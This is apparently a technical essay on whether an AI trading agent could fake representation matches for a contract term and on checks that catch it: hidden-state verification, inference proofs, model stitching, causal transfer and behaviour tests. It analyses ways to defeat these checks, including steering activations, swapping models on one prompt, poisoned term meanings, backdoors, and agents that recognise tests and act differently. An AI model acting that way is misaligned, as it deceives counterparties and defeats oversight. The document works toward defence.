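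In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied which part of a model's activations responds to instructions, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations, and for about 6–7% of the vector for a typical concept.

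When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the J-space across a range of layers. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept left more of it in the J-space than not mentioning it. The researchers also report that such instructions can't alter how the model represents the text outside the J-space.

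### What one direction can do for one term

Suppose the seller's agent wants its vector $h$ for "delivered" to end up at the position $g$ that the buyer would accept. If it can move $h$ by any amount $t$ along one direction $v$ of length 1, its similarity to another term $u_i$ changes by

$$\langle h + tv,\, u_i\rangle - \langle h,\, u_i\rangle = t\,\langle v, u_i\rangle$$

The agent controls only one number, $t$, so all the similarities change in fixed proportions. They can all be right only if $v$ points exactly from $h$ to $g$. If $v$ is off by an angle $\theta$, the smallest remaining distance is $\lVert g-h\rVert \sin\theta$. An error of 60 degrees would leave 87% of the original distance. Controlling more directions reduces the distance only slowly if they are unrelated to the target. In a space of 512 dimensions, the agent would need about 384 such directions to halve the distance.

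A direction with a suitable meaning would do much better. An agent that activated the concept of receipt at the door while processing "delivered" might move the vector roughly the right way. Nearest-neighbour tests tolerate some error, so altering only the J-space part of the vector could change a close result. In an earlier example, the seller's "delivered" had a similarity of 0.80 with the buyer's "dispatched" and 0.72 with the buyer's "delivered". Assume that 7% of each vector's squared length lies in the J-space, and that the buyer's two words have nothing in common there. If the agent replaced the part that matches "dispatched" with the part that matches "delivered", the similarities would become 0.73 and 0.79, and the term would pass. If the initial gap were more than 0.14, the term would still fail. This calculation assumes the most favourable case for the seller, and nobody has shown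 that a model can make such an exact replacement.

The agent would also have to know where $g$ is. The models in the feedback experiments saw a score at every turn, and those that showed any control with a fixed sentence moved the score by less than two points. A trading agent would at best learn whether a term had passed. It could estimate $g$ from public embedding models, as a developer could, but it would then have to translate that estimate into a change in its own activations. None of these studies tested whether a model can do that.

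Spillover is a further obstacle. If the concept of receipt spreads to every term in a list, all the vectors shift by a similar amount. A check that first subtracts the average vector removes the shared part of the shift, so "delivered" would gain nothing relative to "dispatched". Spillover is more likely when the buyer collects its vectors from one continuous text than when it submits each term in a separate prompt, where the agent could respond to "delivered" alone.

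The buyer's choice of layer involves a trade-off. Ji-An and colleagues and Kowalski and colleagues both found control mainly in the deeper layers, so early layers would be harder for the agent to shift. But a changed meaning may hardly show in early layers, judging by the poisoned language models.

### Keeping the other meaning in use

To fake a match, the agent must place its vector correctly and also go on treating handover as delivery. Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread, and its accuracy didn't change. This is weak evidence that the seller could do both, because the meaning of "delivered" is relevant to the seller's task, where it determines when payment is due.

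The results of Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, for relevant concepts, the part of a representation that a model can change also guides its reasoning. They gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the J-space component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. An agent that shifted its representation of "delivered" towards receipt might likewise reason about payment as the buyer would, at least while the shift lasted.

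In the same experiment, when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the replacement. So one internal label can change while routine behaviour follows the original, which would suit a seller. But the researchers made the change from outside the model, and it isn't clear whether a payment decision would work like answering a question about authors or like continuing a text.

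The agent could avoid this conflict by shifting the vector during the check and letting it return before the first invoice. Models can activate a concept for the length of one reply. But the agent would also have to recognise the check and produce the same shift in every context the buyer tries. The fixed-sentence studies repeated one sentence per session, and Kowalski and colleagues averaged over 50 sentences, so neither tested whether a single term keeps a false position across contexts.

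### Signs that the gap is closing

The most direct evidence would be an experiment in which a model with fixed weights moves one ordinary term next to a chosen counterpart in a separately trained model's space. The model's other terms would have to stay in place, the match hold in contexts it hadn't seen, and its decisions still follow the term's original meaning. No study has attempted this. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to control only one direction at a time and left control of several at once to future work.

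Simpler measurements could give an earlier warning. In the benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues, the best result for confining a concept to a chosen layer was 0.054 standard deviations, and the results for confining it to chosen types of word were near zero or negative for almost every model. A clear rise in either would mean that models had begun to place changes where they are told to. Another warning sign would be a model that lowers a concept well below its normal level in a sentence about that concept.

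The trend is mixed. In two Olmo models, the overall score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, although no stage of training targeted this ability. But within most model families, newer models tended to score lower than older ones, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models tested, scored highest. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Claude models tended to activate a requested concept more often. The feedback studies used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the most capable systems available now.

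## Checks that tie reported vectors to what the agent does

Whether or not an agent can steer its own activations, the buyer would be much safer if it knew how the reported vectors relate to the agent's decisions. A structural check cannot rule out two problems. The seller may send vectors from a model that plays no part in its decisions. Even if the vectors come from the right model, "delivered" may lead the seller's agent to a different decision than the buyer's. Researchers have worked on the first problem because customers want to know whether a hosting company runs the model they pay for, and on the second because scientists want to know whether two networks solve a task in the same way.

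### Identifying the model behind the vectors

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that rent out computing power. If a customer pays for answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the company could save money by running a model a tenth of the size. It is hard to tell from the text alone which model wrote an answer. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish text by Llama-2-13B from text by six smaller models, and it wrongly rejected 36.1% of the genuine texts and accepted 58.9% of the others.

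SVIP therefore requires the company to return hidden vectors along with each answer. To prepare the check, a platform that connects customers and companies runs the promised model on many prompts and trains a small network $g$ to compress each prompt's last-layer vectors into about 1,000 numbers. It also trains a predictor $p$ to predict a label from those numbers. In the simplest version, the label depends only on the prompt, for example on which words it contains. The company runs the model, applies $g$ and sends the result, and the customer applies $p$ and compares the prediction with the label. The prediction usually fails on vectors from another model, because $g$ and $p$ learned only from the promised model's vectors.

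A dishonest company can beat this version without running any language model by working out the label and searching for numbers that make $p$ predict that label. This succeeded 99.90% of the time.

The full protocol makes the label depend on a secret $s$ of 48 bits as well. The customer receives the secret, while the company receives only an encoded version $t(s)$, which it attaches to the hidden vectors $h(x)$ before compressing them. The customer accepts if

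$$\big\lVert\, p\big(g(t(s)\oplus h(x))\big) - y(x,s) \,\big\rVert < \eta$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two parts, $y(x,s)$ is the label for prompt $x$ and secret $s$, and the platform sets $\eta$ so that an honest company passes about 95% of the time. The company can no longer aim at the label, because it doesn't know $s$.

In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly rejected an honest company on 3.0–4.4% of prompts and accepted a smaller model on at most 2.4%. With Llama-2-7B in place of Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 3.13% and 0.81%. A customer can combine many prompts, for instance by trusting the company if at least half of 30 pass. Sun and colleagues put the chance that an honest company fails this test at $1.7\times10^{-49}$, but they used a normal approximation, which is unreliable for such rare events. If the prompts are independent, the exact figure is about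 $8\times10^{-17}$, which is still negligible.

Batches work well against a seller that cheats on every prompt, but the seller only needs to cheat on one. If it ran the promised model for 29 prompts and another model for the one about "delivered", about 28 of the 30 would pass and the buyer would trust the seller. Individual failures are weak evidence of cheating because honest failures are nearly as common in this example, so a failed prompt has only about a 52% chance of being the one with the wrong model. It would be better to send several prompts about "delivered" and judge those separately from the rest.

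A company could also try to learn how to defeat the protocol. It could use structural alignment for fraud by training an adapter that translates a cheap model's vectors into the promised model's. This attack needed more than 400 prompts under a single secret to succeed half the time against Llama-2-13B, and more than 600 against Llama-3.1-70B, so the platform changes the secret after 400 to 600 prompts. A company could also pose as a customer to collect secrets together with their encoded versions. With 200,000 pairs, an attacker could recover at most 40% of new secrets, but with a million it recovered 60–92%. The platform can retrain its networks before an attacker collects that many, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

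A more serious weakness for the buyer is that SVIP checks only the vectors for the prompt. The seller could run the promised model on the buyer's prompt, return its true vectors, and have another model or an ordinary program make the decision. This would save a hosting company less money, because it would still have to run the large model on every prompt, but the seller wants a different decision and may not mind the cost. The platform also needs the promised model's weights to prepare the check, so it couldn't do this for a seller that keeps its model private.

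### Proving that a model produced a response

Cryptographic proofs can cover the whole computation, but they have been very slow. Sun and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one response from Llama-2-13B. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the computation.

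The server first commits to the model's weights by publishing a digest. For each query, it also commits to the trace, the list of all the activations it computed. The client then picks a random neuron $j$ in the last layer. The server reveals that neuron's activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ that feed into it and the weights $w_{ij}$ between them, and the client checks that

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

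where $\phi$ is the network's activation function. Next, the client picks one of the neurons that feed into $j$ and repeats the check, and so on back to the input, which the server can't alter because the client supplied it. Anchuri and colleagues found that testing isolated neurons worked badly. Two models' activations tended to disagree only in late layers, so a test in an early layer would usually pass even when the output was wrong.

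The security argument rests on an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, a stronger form of the observation by Klabunde and colleagues. If two models give sufficiently different outputs for a query, their traces are also far apart, except with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. If the random check misses a distant trace with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, a server that runs another model escapes with probability at most

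$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{test}}$$

The researchers tested the assumption on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. The check never missed a model whose behaviour was very different, and three ways of forging a trace also failed. But the bound applies only to a server that honestly reports the trace of some other model. A server that invents its trace could alter a language model's output in ways that a random path would rarely encounter, and the researchers leave protection against this as an open problem. A seller that retrains its model to change one term is also a difficult case, because the retrained model might differ from the committed one in only a few places.

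The client also sees real weights and activations during the check, which many sellers would object to. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for providers that want to keep their models secret. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. With each response, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a trace that fits the commitment and leads to this response, apart from a limited share of errors. The proof convinces the client without revealing the data behind it. It covers hidden reasoning as well as visible text, so unlike SVIP, it ties the response itself to the model.

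Checks have to allow some error because different chips and programs round numbers differently. Earlier proof systems avoided the problem by proving an integer version of the model, which isn't what the provider runs. Song's method recalculates one small block of the computation at a time from the recorded inputs and allows an error based on published rounding limits for that operation. In calibration runs on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication.

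The proof checks only a random sample of blocks and tokens. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With the default $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have a chance of only

$$2^{64}\times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

of getting one past the check. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. A threshold of 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work.

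The check guarantees nothing below the threshold. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this level to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. But the seller's decision might depend on one word in a long message, and even a threshold of 0.1 would miss one altered token in any response of more than ten tokens.

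The buyer could largely avoid this problem by asking for a one-word decision without reasoning. If the word is a single token, the response is just that token and an end marker, so changing the word alters half the tokens, which is no longer below the threshold.

The proofs still take a lot of computation. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took about 450 seconds of GPU time, even in a mode with a weaker guarantee than the default. Song is an independent researcher, and the preprint does not give a full argument that the fastest version reveals nothing secret. Secure hardware could instead sign a statement about the software it runs, but the buyer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

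### What a proof leaves open

Suppose a better system removed all these limits. Let $c$ be the seller's commitment, and let $f_c$ and $r_c$ be the embedding function and action rule it contains. For an input $x$, an ideal proof would establish

$$z = f_c(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = r_c\big(f_c(x)\big)$$

where $z$ is the vector the seller reports and $y$ is the decision. Vectors from another model would fail, because they wouldn't equal $f_c(x)$. FlashProve-Next doesn't yet provide this, since it hides all activations and the buyer needs to see the vector for "delivered". The seller would also have to prove that the vector it reports is one of the values in its trace. This looks feasible because the provider has already committed to many of those values, but Song doesn't describe it.

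Even the ideal proof doesn't exclude an agent with an honest embedding function and an altered action rule. If the rule runs in separate invoicing software, the commitment doesn't cover it, and the proof concerns only $z$. If the seller includes the altered rule in the commitment, both equations hold. The buyer then knows that the seller's agent followed its committed rule, but not whether the rule treats "delivered" as receipt at the door.

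Several other tricks pass these proofs for the same reason. A hidden prompt could tell the agent to treat handover as delivery, and the proof would show only that the prompt hadn't changed. Song also says that such proofs can't rule out backdoors in the committed weights. If an agent could steer its own activations, the shifted vectors would still be true outputs of the committed model.

The proof can prevent the seller from presenting one agent for testing and using another for trading. The buyer can test the committed agent before signing and write into the contract that it will pay only invoices that come with a proof that the same agent issued them. The committed computation then includes the agent's decision. The seller can still give the agent false tracking data, because the proof doesn't establish that the inputs are true.

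### Stitching and its critics

Once the agent is fixed, the buyer can investigate whether it uses "delivered" the same way the buyer's own agent does. Stitching helps by testing whether one model can use another's representations. Researchers keep both models fixed and train only a connecting map $T$, usually a linear map plus a shift. They may train it to produce the correct labels, to reproduce the receiving model's usual outputs, or to reproduce its usual vectors at the point of connection.

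The direction matters a great deal to the buyer. Let $f_S$ and $r_S$ be the earlier and later parts of the seller's agent, and $f_B$ and $r_B$ those of the buyer's. The two possible stitched agents are

$$r_B\big(T(f_S(x))\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_S\big(T(f_B(x))\big)$$

Feeding the buyer's vectors into the seller's later layers tests the seller's action rule, which is left out when the seller's vectors go into the buyer's later layers. For example, the buyer could feed in its own vector for a parcel in a van and see whether the seller's agent demands payment. The seller would have to give access to those layers or run them under a proof, and the rule would have to be in the network instead of in separate software.

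A successful stitch can still be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together models with very different biases. They even connected models trained on different tasks and types of data, and clusters of random noise, to networks that recognise digits or photographs.

Linear algebra suggests why noise can work. Suppose the noise forms ten clusters, one for each digit, and the cluster centres $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ are linearly independent. Then for any ten target vectors $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ there is a linear map with

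$$T c_i = t_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

If each target is a vector that the receiving network classifies as the right digit, training $T$ connects the noise to the digits. The stitched network then gives correct answers, even though the noise contains no information about the shapes of digits.

The map $T$ could hide a difference over "delivered" in the same way. Suppose the buyer trains $T$ on every kind of situation, including parcels in transit, until the stitched agent gives the buyer's answers. $T$ could learn to send the buyer's vector for "parcel in a van" to the seller's agent's vector for a parcel still in the warehouse. The seller's agent would then withhold payment as the buyer expects, and the test would pass even though the two agents still differ over "delivered".

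The buyer can guard against this by fitting $T$ only to uncontroversial situations and testing it on parcels in transit. Insulla and colleagues also suggest repeating the stitching with a network with random weights. Any success with the random network must come from training the map, so it isn't evidence of shared meaning.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and change the data used to train $T$. They argue that ordinary stitching ignores which differences between inputs a model disregards. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have another image $x'$ that the first model represents almost identically:

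$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} \le \rho$$

where $f$ is the part of the first model before the connection and $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They train $T$ on these altered images, using the second model's own response to each as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images. If both models rely on the same features, the second model responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and $T$ learns a useful map. If the second model relies on other features, $x'$ may look meaningless to it. The targets are then wrong, and the stitched network fails on ordinary images.

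In one experiment, the receiving model had learned to classify ordinary photographs, while the first model had learned to rely on a single coloured pixel that revealed the class. The two still scored as highly similar under standard stitching in the deep layers. With the altered images, their agreement quickly dropped to chance, while models that differed only in their random starting values kept much more of their agreement.

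Athanasiadis and colleagues also added such pixels to the training images when neither model had seen them before. In standard stitching, the connecting map learned to use the pixels by itself, which the new method mostly prevented. The new method doesn't help when researchers train the map on the correct labels alone, because the second model's responses then don't affect the targets. The results held for several types of network, but the study covers only image classifiers. There is also no independent measure of true similarity to compare the scores with.

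A version for contracts would look for descriptions that the seller's agent represents almost identically. If "collected by the carrier" and "received by the customer" were such a pair, the buyer would know that the seller's agent has lost a distinction that the buyer's agent needs. Nobody has yet tested this on text, where a search would have to change whole words instead of gradually adjusting pixels. The check also wouldn't expose the altered action rule if the stitch leads into the buyer's agent.

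### Moving one piece of information between models

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses a stricter test that transfers only the information that affects behaviour and does so in both directions. The method learns a rotation $Q$ (with a change of scale) for each model, so that the relevant information occupies a few coordinates and everything else occupies the rest. It then replaces those few coordinates in the target model with the ones from the source model:

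$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_t^{-1}\big[(I - D_t)\,Q_t\,h_t + D_s\,Q_s\,h_s\big]$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the target's and source's vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrices $D_t$ and $D_s$ select the relevant coordinates. The target model continues from $h_{\text{new}}$, and Grant checks whether its behavior matches the transferred information. The score is the share of correct outcomes in the worst-performing direction. Training also includes swaps between two inputs of the same model, which helps keep irrelevant activity out of the selected coordinates.

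Grant tested it mainly on networks that count. A network sees between 1 and 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of responses. If one network has counted three and another seven, transferring the first network's count to the second should make the second produce three responses.

Counts transferred well between two recurrent networks (which carry a stored state from one symbol to the next) that had different starting values. Transfer mostly failed between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though the two designs give the same answers and CKA and a related measure suggested that their hidden vectors were quite similar. Earlier research had shown that these transformers recompute the count at each step instead of storing it, so replacing the stored vector doesn't have the expected effect.

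Comparing Grant's method with stitching supports stitching's critics. Stitching between two recurrent networks worked almost perfectly with a map of only two dimensions, while Grant's method needed about four to transfer the behaviour. Grant explains that stitching can draw on information in the source's vector that the source model never uses. Stitching also replaces the target's whole vector, so the map needs only one suitable vector for each possible outcome.

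In one experiment, Grant trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be either toxic or non-toxic. Behaviour transferred more accurately between two toxic copies than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, which is encouraging for a buyer that fears a seller has retrained a standard model. But for non-toxic copies, transfer to one another and transfer to toxic copies did not differ significantly in accuracy. Toxicity also affects far more of a model's behaviour than one contract term does.

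For "delivered", the buyer would have to decide what counts as a correct transfer. Suppose each agent has an internal component that is 1 when it regards the goods as delivered and 0 otherwise. For a parcel in a van, the seller's component is 1. The buyer copies that value into its own agent, which then pays. In the version that transfers all the relevant information at once, Grant takes the source model's behaviour as the correct answer. The transfer succeeds by that standard, because the seller's agent would also treat payment as due. The component has the same effect on behaviour in both agents, but they set it to 1 under different conditions. If the contract's definition determines the correct answer, the buyer's agent should have withheld payment, and the transfer fails.

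The method also needs access to both agents' internals. Grant proposes a variant for cases where researchers can record a system's activity but not change it, as is often true of brains. The variant transferred behaviour into the restricted model better than stitching did, but Grant could measure this only because the restriction was simulated. A buyer that can read the seller's vectors but not change them couldn't confirm that the variant had worked.

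### Testing where the meanings part

A causal transfer that uses only parcels in the warehouse and parcels at the door would succeed under either meaning. On most orders the parcel arrives before the money is due, so the two meanings lead to different payments only when goods are lost or delayed in transit. The choice of cases therefore matters at least as much as the method. The buyer can test these cases without any access to vectors, by describing a lost or delayed shipment and asking the seller's agent whether payment is due.

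Suppose 1% of random test cases involve a loss or delay in transit. The chance that $n$ independent cases include at least one of them is

$$p = 1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 63% for 100 cases. The buyer would need 299 for a 95% chance. If only one case in a thousand were of this kind, 100 tests would include one less than 10% of the time. A test built for the difference needs a single case: the carrier has collected the parcel and lost it, so is payment due? An agent that follows the handover meaning will answer yes, and one that follows the receipt meaning will answer no.

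To build such a test, the buyer first has to think of the rival meaning, which is often easy because the possible meanings follow the parcel's route. "Delivered" could mean that the carrier has collected the parcel, it has reached the local depot, it is at the buyer's door, or the customer has signed for it. If the buyer means arrival at the door, two cases are enough to separate its meaning from the other three. One is a parcel at the depot, where an agent that uses either of the earlier points will demand payment too soon. The other is an unsigned parcel at the door, where an agent that waits for a signature won't treat payment as due. Rival meanings off this route, such as delivery to a neighbour, need their own cases. Random cases are still useful for differences the buyer hasn't imagined.

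The correct answers should come from the written contract. If the buyer compares the seller's answers with those of its own agent, it will miss a poisoned meaning that both agents share. The buyer would expose the poisoning by checking its own agent's answers against the contract.

An agent that recognises a behaviour test may answer as expected but act differently in a real transaction. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem with hosting companies, where a company that detects prompts from a known benchmark can run the promised model for those alone. A commitment to the seller's agent doesn't solve this, because the ability to recognise tests can be part of the committed model.

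Suppose the seller's agent recognises 90% of targeted tests. If it recognises each one independently, ten tests expose it with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If all ten have the same style, it may recognise all or none of them, and the chance of exposing it stays near 10%. The buyer should therefore vary the wording and make the tests look like routine messages about real orders. Small real orders are harder to recognise as tests, but the agent could behave well on them and cheat only when more money is at stake.

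The table shows how each check performs against the three routes to a false match. The poisoning entries apply when the seller has moved the buyer's "delivered" towards the handover meaning.

| Check | Honest vectors with an altered action rule | Poisoned data | Chosen or substituted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-term check on terms the buyer names | Misses it | Misses it | Catches omitted terms but misses vectors from another model |
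| SVIP | Misses it | Misses it | Catches vectors from another model if the promised model's weights are available |
| Proof of inference | Misses it unless the commitment includes the rule and the buyer reads or tests that rule | Misses it | Catches vectors from another model if the proof covers the reported vectors |
| Stitching into the buyer's agent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Stitching into the seller's agent, or causal transfer | Catches it if the rule is in the network and the cases include goods in transit | Catches it if the correct answers come from the contract | Catches a different meaning only if the seller opens the model that makes its decisions |
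| Questions about goods lost in transit | Catches it unless the agent recognises the test | Catches it if the correct answers come from the contract and the agent doesn't recognise the test | Catches a different meaning, whatever vectors the seller sent, unless the agent recognises the test |
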